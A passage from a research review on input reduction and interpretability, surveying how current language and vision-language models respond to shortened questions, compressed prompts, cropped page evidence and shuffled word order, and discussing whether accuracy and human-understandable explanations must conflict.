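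An auditor could delete "girl IsA child" and see whether the answer changes, but this is the leave-one-out test again, applied to relations instead of words. The two facts could also be redundant, like "superb" and "wonderful" in the film review, so that deleting only one has no effect.

Boufouss and colleagues did not measure how easily people can read the lists. They propose a study in which people correct wrong predictions by editing the relations. Running input reduction on the lists would also be useful, because the classifier might still answer "entailment" when the only relation left from the premise is "coach CapableOf watch".

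## Large models given shortened questions or partial pictures

The models that Feng and colleagues tested in 2018 could only pick a span, a label or a short answer from a list. Current language models write their answers freely and can reply that a question makes no sense. This might keep them from answering "Colorado Springs experiments" when the question is cut down to "did".

Researchers have shortened the input of large models in three ways: removing words by a fixed rule of grammar, removing text for as long as the output stays the same, and cutting pictures of pages down to the parts that people marked as evidence. The second method is the closest to input reduction, but no published study seems to apply it to the words of a question in a current model.

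### Removing words by grammar

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested the popular advice to save money by writing prompts the way a caveman talks. They gave eight models 11,465 questions from five datasets, each in full and at four levels of cutting:

- level 1 drops function words such as "the", "of", "and" and "can"
- level 2 keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers
- level 3 keeps only nouns and numbers
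- level 4 keeps only the first 15 of those nouns and numbers

A program that labels parts of speech makes the cuts, so every model gets the same shortened text. It removes words throughout the message, including from any passage, which Feng and colleagues left intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Full | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
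|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.1 | 42.2 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 41.9 | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 41.2 | 25.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 14.9 | 6.8 | 0.1 |

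Accuracy mostly falls as words go. GPT-5.4 loses 8 points with the function words and Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses 31. (The list of model versions gives an August 2025 version of GPT-5 under the name GPT-5.4, so the top row may describe that older model.)

Some of these scores reflect the scoring method more than the models' ability. A program extracts the answer from each response and marks the response wrong if it can't recognise one. The two Claude models have low arithmetic scores here, but they scored 97.1% and 95.1% on the same uncut problems when the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final line starting with "Answer:". On another dataset, the program could extract an answer from only 3.7% of Sonnet's responses to uncut questions, so Sonnet's apparent gain at level 1 is probably not real. The scores for GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B differed by no more than about six points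 between the two sets of instructions, so those rows are easier to trust.

The scores in the later columns are also hard to interpret because Adeyemi and colleagues allowed shorter responses as the questions got shorter. The limit was 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) for full questions and 300, 200, 150 and 20 at the four levels. At level 4, responses averaged 19.8 tokens across all models and datasets, so nearly all of them hit the limit, often before reaching an answer. The near-zero scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether a model could use the 15 words. The limit probably affected scores at level 3 too, since Haiku's responses on one dataset averaged 146.7 tokens out of a possible 150. The cleanest comparison is between the full questions and level 1.

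At level 1, questions were about 15 tokens shorter, but three of the four commercial models wrote 10 to 18 more tokens per response. GPT-4o's responses stayed the same length. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the total cost rose by 3 to 15% for those three models. Adeyemi and colleagues describe the longer responses as compensation for the missing words. A model might, for example, use the extra text to work out the full question, which DrQA couldn't do, but the lengths alone don't show what the extra text was for.

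### A fixed cut is not a search

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. Adeyemi and colleagues also tried LLMLingua-2, a program trained to shorten prompts, which cut this problem to about half its length. The short version keeps the 16, the three and the $2 but loses the "four". A reader would calculate (16 − 3) × 2 = 26. A model that did the same would be marked wrong, even though it used the remaining information sensibly. With about half of each problem gone, three models scored between 20 and 35% on GSM8K.

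Input reduction removes words only when the model's answer stays the same, but shortening a question by a grammar rule involves no such check. These results are therefore closer to those from Longpre and colleagues' test with randomly cut questions. BERT's score fell sharply in that test, even though it kept its answers on questions shortened by input reduction.

The collapse in accuracy doesn't show that current models are free of the 2018 problem, because a grammar rule produces only one shortened version of each question. There are 142,506 ways to keep five words of a 30-word question, and with a different five the model might give the same answer even though the words mean nothing to a person.

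### Declining to answer

BoolQ, another of the five datasets, consists of yes/no questions about passages, so random guessing would be right about half the time. At level 3, GPT-4o scored 5.7%, Haiku 6.7% and Sonnet 5.5%. Scores this far below guessing suggest that most responses contained no recognisable "yes" or "no". The length limit may have cut some of them off. In others, the model may have said that the text wasn't a question, or asked what the user meant.

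The scoring treats all of these as errors, but condition (B) depends on what a person could do with the same words. A person given only a list of nouns would also say "I can't tell", so that would be a sensible answer from a model. A useful test would count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

The models in the 2018 experiments couldn't decline to answer. A second version of SQuAD, released the same year, added questions that the passage doesn't answer and gives models credit for leaving them blank. Input reduction stops when the model's answer changes, so declining to answer would also stop it. Ideally, this would happen before the team's name was removed from the Broncos question.

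Refusals alone are not a good measure either, because a model could refuse every short question, including those people can answer. For example, "man riding" is a good question next to a picture of a man on an elephant. Researchers would need to measure both how often a model answers questions that people can't and how often it refuses questions that people can answer. A model that refused every reduced question would score 0% on the first measure, which is perfect, and 100% on the second, which is the worst possible.

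### Removing text until the output changes

The delta debugging study by Alfageeh and colleagues is the closest work to input reduction on recent models. They shortened a single 1,749-character worked example that shows a model how to turn programming tasks into logical formulas. They did not shorten the tasks that the model then had to convert.

The amount of text left varied a lot between models. With random variation in the output turned off, the search removed 87.3% of the example for Llama-3.3-70B, leaving about 29 tokens, but only 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B, leaving about 153. The search generally left less text for larger models, although model family predicted the amount better than size did.

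Alfageeh and colleagues then gave each model's shortened example to the other five models. Eight of the 30 pairings produced no valid output. The other 22 reproduced an average of 78.1% of the expected content, or about 57% if the failures count as zero. Mistral's long remnant averaged 88.8% on the other models, but Llama's 29 tokens averaged less than half. Alfageeh and colleagues think very short remnants rely on what one particular model already tends to produce. If so, these remnants are more like the pixels that suited only one image classifier than like the reduced SNLI inputs, on which a second model usually gave the same answer.

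However, a model can do without an example of the desired format much more easily than without the question. If the example is missing, the task is still clear and the model may be able to guess the format, but a question cut down to "did" no longer shows what the task is.

Other researchers have shortened the model's written reasoning. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, repeatedly removed the reasoning step that seemed to matter least, as long as the answer stayed the same. On GSM8K, GPT-5's reasoning shrank from 9.8 steps to 3.8 on average, and 96% of the answers stayed the same. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) removes tokens from the reasoning one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduces the probability of the answer, or of the answer and the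 reasoning together. These methods resemble input reduction, but the model still has the full question and may fill in the missing steps.

Many programs shorten prompts to save money, but they don't necessarily choose words by their importance to the model that answers. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) scores the words with a separate, much smaller BERT model and keeps the high-scoring ones. Removing 20% of the prompt this way preserved most models' performance on four tasks. But the scores measure the words' importance to BERT, so the remaining words don't explain the larger model's answer.

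Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, had language models rewrite prompts instead of deleting words from them. Their 60 test prompts, also written by language models, averaged 128 words. In the best result for Llama-3.1-8B, the shortened prompt was 4% as long as the original, or about five words for an average prompt. The responses to the original and shortened prompts scored 0.89 on BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts by comparing the embeddings of their words and gives identical texts a 1.

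Five words seem unlikely to preserve an open-ended question and its context, so the measure may be lenient. Adeyemi and colleagues had models write responses without function words and report an average BERTScore of 0.858 between these and the models' normal responses. By a stricter test of meaning, about half of the shortened responses were correct but no longer matched the normal ones. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity score can miss nuances and suggest adding tests with people.

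### How to repeat the 2018 experiment

The amount of computation is unlikely to be the obstacle. An 11-word question takes 65 leave-one-out runs, so a thousand such questions would take 65,000, each producing only a short answer. The passage or picture would stay whole, as in 2018.

Running this experiment on current models would require new passages and questions. SQuAD has been public since 2016, and a model that saw the Tesla passage and its questions in training might recall the answer from a fragment. The experiment would also need a rule for when two answers are the same, because "experiments in Colorado Springs" should count as "Colorado Springs experiments".

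Confidence is harder to measure when a model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning it happened to write. Researchers could run every shortened question 20 times and count how often the model gives its original answer. That would take 1.3 million runs for the thousand questions, which is manageable for a small model.

The instructions should let the model decline to answer. People would then answer the reduced questions, as they did in 2018, along with questions cut at random to the same length. If people did almost as well on the reduced questions as on the full ones, the model would meet condition (B). If the search still reduced questions to words like "did", the 2018 finding would hold for that model too.

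### Narrowing a page to the evidence

People can also choose which parts of the input to keep. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take both text and images, using page images from 80 scientific papers. Annotators drew boxes around complete units, such as a paragraph or a figure with its caption, before any questions were written, so they could not fit the boxes to a particular question. Experts then wrote 1,623 questions and chose the boxes needed to answer each one. Every question had to be answerable from its boxes alone.

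Each model answered the questions when given the whole paper, when given only the pages with the evidence, and when given only the chosen boxes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Whole paper | Right pages | Chosen boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.43 | 81.39 | 85.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.02 | 79.98 | 81.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.99 | 68.45 | 74.31 |
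| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.95 | 69.69 | 77.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.30 | 60.51 | 65.87 |

All twelve models that Yu and colleagues tested without extra training improved when the input was cut from the whole paper to the right pages, and again when it was cut from those pages to boxes. The first cut raised scores by about 32 points on average and the second by less than 6, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the right page. BERT also improved when whole sentences were marked, but not when scattered words were. Models seem to cope well with a shortened input when the remaining parts are complete and look normal.

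These models can therefore be accurate on evidence that a person can read. But people chose that evidence, so the result doesn't show what a model relied on when it had the whole paper. Choosing the boxes also makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to find the relevant parts itself.

Yu and colleagues addressed that question more directly by having the models draw the boxes. Each model got the right pages and the question and marked the regions it considered relevant. Qwen3.5-27B then answered from those regions alone. When it used the regions it had marked itself, it was right 51.26% of the time, compared with 69.69% on the full pages and 77.02% on the boxes that people chose. The regions it marked were often not enough for it to answer correctly.

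Part of the problem may be that drawing the boxes requires exact coordinates. Kimi-K2.5 answered 79.98% of the questions correctly from the full pages, but its boxes had an average overlap of only 7.17% with the right ones (the shared area divided by the total area that the two sets of boxes cover). A model that answered so well probably used the right regions, and it may just be bad at giving their positions.

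None of the three inputs leaves out the picture entirely, which would show how many answers a model can guess or remember. This matters because older VQA models often answered from the question's wording, and because the papers are public and may have been in the training data. Qwen3-VL-8B's 9.30% on whole papers is some evidence that it can guess few of the answers, but a long document may also cause a model to miss questions it could otherwise have guessed.

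### Asking the model which words mattered

Asking a model which words its answer depended on would be much simpler. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models can learn to identify these words correctly. They added a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions. Then they removed the hint and recorded whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed, and to what. This is leave-one-out, except that they removed a whole hint instead of one word and compared answers instead of confidence.

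They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict both results from the question and the hint. They compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B, and with Qwen3-8B without this training.

| Model making the prediction | Both parts right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about half. A user who asked this model whether the hint had mattered would usually be told that it hadn't.

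Training helped a great deal, and it helped more when the model was predicting its own behaviour. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings, but there is a simpler possible explanation for this task. The trained copy has roughly the same knowledge as Qwen3-8B, so it could answer the question without the hint and compare. That would predict the original model's behaviour well without requiring any information about how the original reached its answer. Llama would do worse because its knowledge is different.

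The hint is also unusually easy to remove, because doing so leaves an ordinary question. Removing "Broncos" leaves a broken question, and a model trained on hints might not correctly predict its own answer to that. Li and colleagues say people should always check such reports with stricter methods in high-stakes uses.

The same training could use ordinary question words. If it worked on DrQA's mistake, the model would accurately report that its answer stays "Stanford University" when "Broncos" is removed. That would warn the user of the flaw, but it wouldn't tell them what happens if "Panthers" replaces "Broncos".

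## Whether accuracy and understandable explanation must conflict

The models in Feng and colleagues' experiments met condition (A), high full-input accuracy, but mostly failed (B), which requires that a person can reach the model's answer from the reduced input. It is tempting to conclude that accuracy itself is the problem. The argument would go like this:

1. The tested models are accurate on full inputs.
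2. People usually can't reach the answer from these models' reduced inputs.
3. Any equally accurate model would have the same problem.
4. Therefore, no model can be accurate and also meet (B).

The experiments support the first two steps for three models, but they don't support the third step, which the conclusion depends on. Feng and colleagues don't make this argument. They mainly blame ordinary training and call for new training objectives.

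If the training is at fault, a model trained differently could be just as accurate without the problem. The retrained models moved in that direction with almost no change in accuracy. If the dataset is at fault, a model trained on better questions could also avoid the problem. The third step would hold only if the task or the form of the explanation made success impossible, for example because no short set of words could justify certain answers to a person.

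### Answers to fragments

Full-input accuracy depends on how a model answers full inputs, while (B) depends mostly on how it answers fragments. In principle, any set of answers to full inputs could be combined with any set of answers to fragments. For example, a model could answer every full question correctly and reply "can't tell" to every fragment that a person couldn't answer. Input reduction would then always stop at something a person could answer, at worst the full question.

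This works only if the model can answer "can't tell", which is not one of SNLI's three labels. Whichever label a model gives to a meaningless fragment, hypotheses with that label can shrink to the fragment without changing the answer. If the model labels all nonsense neutral, this can still happen to neutral pairs, but not to contradictions or entailments. The task therefore sets a limit that a fourth label would remove. SQuAD's first version has no "can't tell" either, but a model could answer every meaningless question with a useless span such as "stayed at the", which is almost never the right answer to a real question.

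Human accuracy is another limit. Crowd workers got about a quarter of the entailments wrong even with the full hypothesis, and someone who can't work out the answer from the full text will rarely do so from a shorter version. A model that is more accurate than people will therefore fail (B) on some examples, however sensible its reduced inputs are.

### Word order

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, but only the first follows from the premise "A dog bites a man". A person who gets the three words as an unordered list can't tell which sentence they came from. No change in training can fix this, because the answer depends on word order, which the list leaves out.

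Input reduction and heatmaps both keep words in their original order, so a person can answer from a few words such as "dog bites man." But neither method shows whether the model used that order. Either one could pick out the same three words for a model that ignored order completely.

Some accurate models seem to rely on word order less than people would expect. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both sentences of each MultiNLI pair so that no word kept its place, and made 100 versions of every pair. RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the normal pairs correctly, and for 98.7% of the pairs it gave the right label to at least one shuffled version. With 100 tries per pair, however, random guessing would also almost always be right at least once.

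The pairs that RoBERTa originally got right are more informative. On average, it gave the right label to 70.7% of their shuffled versions. Guessing would give about 33%, and a model that ignored word order would give 100%, so RoBERTa used order to some extent. InferSent, an older network with an accuracy of 65.8%, gave the right label to 84.2% of the shuffled versions of the pairs it had got right, so in this comparison the more accurate model was also more sensitive to order.

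Two experts tried to label 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa got all of them right, but only because Sinha and colleagues had chosen pairs that it labeled correctly. The test shows that people find such text hard to use, but it doesn't measure how much better the model is at using it.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, found something similar on five tasks with two possible answers. When they shuffled one sentence in each example, BERT-based models kept 75 to 90% of their correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing. When they swapped two nouns to produce the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", RoBERTa was still 99% confident that a sentence about Phillips managing Apollo contained the answer. A helpful person might have assumed the question contained a mistake and answered it anyway. Pham and colleagues cite evidence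 that people also overlook word order when one reading is much more plausible.

Models apparently don't have to ignore word order to be accurate. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped, then trained it on the actual task. On RTE, a small inference dataset, its accuracy on shuffled versions of examples it had got right was 64.01%, compared with 80.76% for ordinary RoBERTa. Its average accuracy on normal examples was slightly higher, at 73.21% compared with 72.20%. On SQuAD 2.0, the average F1 rose from 80.62 to 80.75, though accuracy on film reviews fell by 0.28 points. The changes on normal examples are small enough to be chance, but there was no general loss.

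Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be unsure about shuffled pairs, much as Feng and colleagues had done with reduced inputs. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 90.5% to 90.8%, while the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points on two rounds of ANLI, where it was already worse than guessing. A third is about what we would expect from a model that gives all shuffled text the same label, because that label is right for a third of the pairs. Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement because the share is still far from zero, but with only three labels it would be hard to lower the share further.

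*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* avoids this by adding a label for invalid input. The 2023 study found that a BERT model trained this way on MultiNLI became highly sensitive to word order, even on ANLI, which it had not been trained on.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could extract the answers to competition maths problems from written reasoning. They still scored 62 to 90% when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced them. The answer may often have been among the shuffled words, which would make the task easier. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models had to restore scrambled expressions. Even for expressions they could explain well, they succeeded 40.2% of the time when two pairs of neighbours stayed together and only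 18.4% when none did.

### Negation

A few words can be enough to make sense of a negated sentence. If the premise describes two dogs running through a field, a person who sees only "dogs not outside" from "The dogs are not outside" can still recognize the contradiction.

Shortening a sentence without changing its meaning is harder when the sentence contains several claims and negates only one. "The man who is not wearing a hat is smiling" can be cut to "man not smiling", which keeps the words in order but reverses the meaning. If the premise describes a smiling man without a hat, it entails the full sentence and contradicts the short one. A model that classified both correctly would change its answer, so input reduction wouldn't produce this cut. But a method that scores words once and keeps the top three could. Keeping whole phrases, such as "not wearing a hat", would prevent the mistake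 but leave a few more words.

### Counting and absence

Shortening the question "How many dogs are on the sofa?" to "many dogs sofa" is fine, because a person who has the whole picture can still count the dogs. The remaining words identify what to count, while the reason for the answer is in the picture.

Now suppose the explanation has to cut down the picture as well. Three small patches with a dog in each show that there are at least three dogs, but not that there are exactly three, because a fourth could be in the missing part. To justify "three", the explanation has to let a person check the rest of the sofa.

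The neutral label has the same difficulty. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the premise about two dogs in a field doesn't mention a stick or the dogs' age. A reader can see this from the words "catch stick", but only with the whole premise. If the premise is cut to "dogs", "The pets are sitting on a couch" also looks neutral, although it contradicts the full premise. Feng and colleagues left the premise whole, so a short explanation of a neutral label was possible in their experiment.

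Entailment depends on completeness in a different way, because every detail of the hypothesis has to follow from the premise. A reader who sees only "animals" from "There are animals outdoors" can't rule out that the rest of the sentence says something false. This may partly explain why people did so much worse on reduced entailments than on reduced contradictions, where one clashing word can be enough.

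Explanations can still be understandable, but some answers need longer ones. An SNLI premise is a single caption that takes a few seconds to read, but checking that a long passage never mentions something takes much more work.

### Many equally accurate models

These cases leave a good deal of room for a model that meets both conditions, but they don't show that anyone can build one. Research on simpler kinds of data offers one reason for optimism. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should design models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain ones that are not.

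Such models may be easier to find than they seem. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study the "Rashomon set", named after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. It contains every model f whose error on the training data is close to the lowest error that any model in the chosen family achieves:

error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

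If the lowest error is 5% and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 6% belongs to the set. When the set is large, we can reasonably expect some of its members to have other useful properties, such as simplicity. Semenova and colleagues prove that simple members exist under certain assumptions about how well simple models can imitate complex ones. They also tested decision trees and polynomials of increasing size on 52 public datasets. On every dataset, the training error fell and then levelled off as the models grew, so further complexity gained very little.

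This evidence comes mostly from tables of numbers and categories, not from language, as supporters of the argument largely accept. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) claims that very simple models do about as well as complex ones for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) also focuses on such problems, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) links the good performance of simple models to noise in the data. Language tasks have some noise too, since people disagree about labels, but complex models clearly do better on them. On SQuAD, the simple word-matching rule did far worse than neural networks.

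Rudin's examples include computer vision, so she doesn't limit her case to tables. A more relevant reply is that condition (B) requires a model whose reduced inputs make sense, not a simple model. Language models with almost the same accuracy can respond very differently to damaged inputs, as Sinha and colleagues' two versions of RoBERTa did. Accurate language models therefore vary a lot in the relevant way, though this doesn't show that any of them meets (B).

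### The cost of restricting the choice

The case for a trade-off starts from a simple fact about choosing from a smaller set. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat the demand for interpretability as a rule that some models are allowed and others are not. If H is the set of all models under consideration and H_I is the set of interpretable ones, then

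lowest error in H_I ≥ lowest error in H

because every model in H_I is also in H. The same holds for the fit to the training data. The restriction can leave the best attainable fit unchanged or make it worse, but it can't improve it.

Choosing from a smaller set of models can improve accuracy on new data. Training on a limited number of examples rarely finds the best model in a large set, since many models fit those examples by luck. A smaller set leaves fewer chances for a lucky fit. The table uses invented numbers.

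| Models allowed | Training data | Lowest possible error | Extra error from limited data | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | little | 4% | 5 points | 9% |
| Interpretable only | little | 6% | 2 points | 8% |
| All | plenty | 4% | 0.5 points | 4.5% |
| Interpretable only | plenty | 6% | 0.2 points | 6.2% |

The restriction helps when data is scarce but lowers accuracy by 1.7 points when data is plentiful, because the larger set's disadvantage has almost disappeared by then. SNLI has over half a million pairs, so the restriction is less likely to help there, although large networks can overfit even large datasets.

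Dziugaite and colleagues leave the definition of "interpretable" open. In one of their examples, which is close to (B), the allowed models could be image classifiers whose highlighted regions make sense to a group of people. However, they assume that people judge each model as a whole, whereas reduced inputs can make sense for one question and not for the next.

The restricted-choice argument is compatible with the argument from many good models, because the lowest error may be the same with and without the restriction. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. That would be a conflict in principle. A measured loss of accuracy, such as the one Boufouss and colleagues found on SNLI and ANLI, applies to one design trained in one way, and another design might lose less.

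Sometimes a suitable model exists but is too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic. Suppose a correct rule has the form "A or B or C", where A, B and C are each a list of conditions that must all hold. Learning a rule in this form from examples is infeasible in general, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. But the same rule can be written in a longer form that a computer can learn efficiently, as a list of requirements that are each met when at least one of three conditions holds. If A, B and C have five conditions each, the long form has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 requirements. Both forms give the same answers, so requiring the more readable one increases computing time without reducing accuracy. The hardness results for finding the smallest sufficient set of words also concern how much computation the search takes, not whether such a set exists.

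### Explanations richer than a set of words

Some of the limits above come from using separate words, and Feng and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of interpretation beyond word heatmaps. The smallest step beyond separate words is to use phrases, which preserve local word order and keep "not" next to what it negates. A reader still has to check whether the surrounding text changes a phrase's meaning.

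Relations can record who did what even in an unordered list. In Boufouss and colleagues' format, "dog bites man" becomes "dog CapableOf bite" and "man ReceivesAction bite", while "man bites dog" swaps the two nouns. Negated actions have their own relation, which keeps the whole verb phrase together, and explicit numbers become properties, as in "man HasProperty two".

The format has gaps, though. "A dog bites a man and a cat bites a boy" would give two biters and two victims without showing which animal bit whom. Adding a relation that links each biter to its victim would fix this, but it would also give the reader more to check.

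An auditor who checks such a list line by line can find false relations but not missing ones. The system allows at most eight relations per statement, so the premise's list may omit one that contradicts the hypothesis. The classifier may then wrongly answer "neutral" even if every listed relation is correct. For neutral labels, an auditor would also have to reread the premise to check for omissions.

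Boufouss and colleagues describe an earlier fact-checking system, ProoFVer, that also shows how the answer follows from the evidence. It writes a proof as a series of small changes that turn the evidence into the claim, labels each change with a logical relation, and derives the verdict from those labels alone. Checking each step takes a person much more work than glancing at a heatmap, but the verdict actually depends on those steps.

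Full sentences can express all the hard cases directly, as in "The premise doesn't mention a stick" or "There are three dogs on the sofa and no others". A reader can check the first against the premise and the second against the picture, but these checks only establish whether the sentence is true. A model could choose "neutral" because the hypothesis contained the word "tall" and then write "The premise doesn't mention a stick", and the reader couldn't tell from the explanation.
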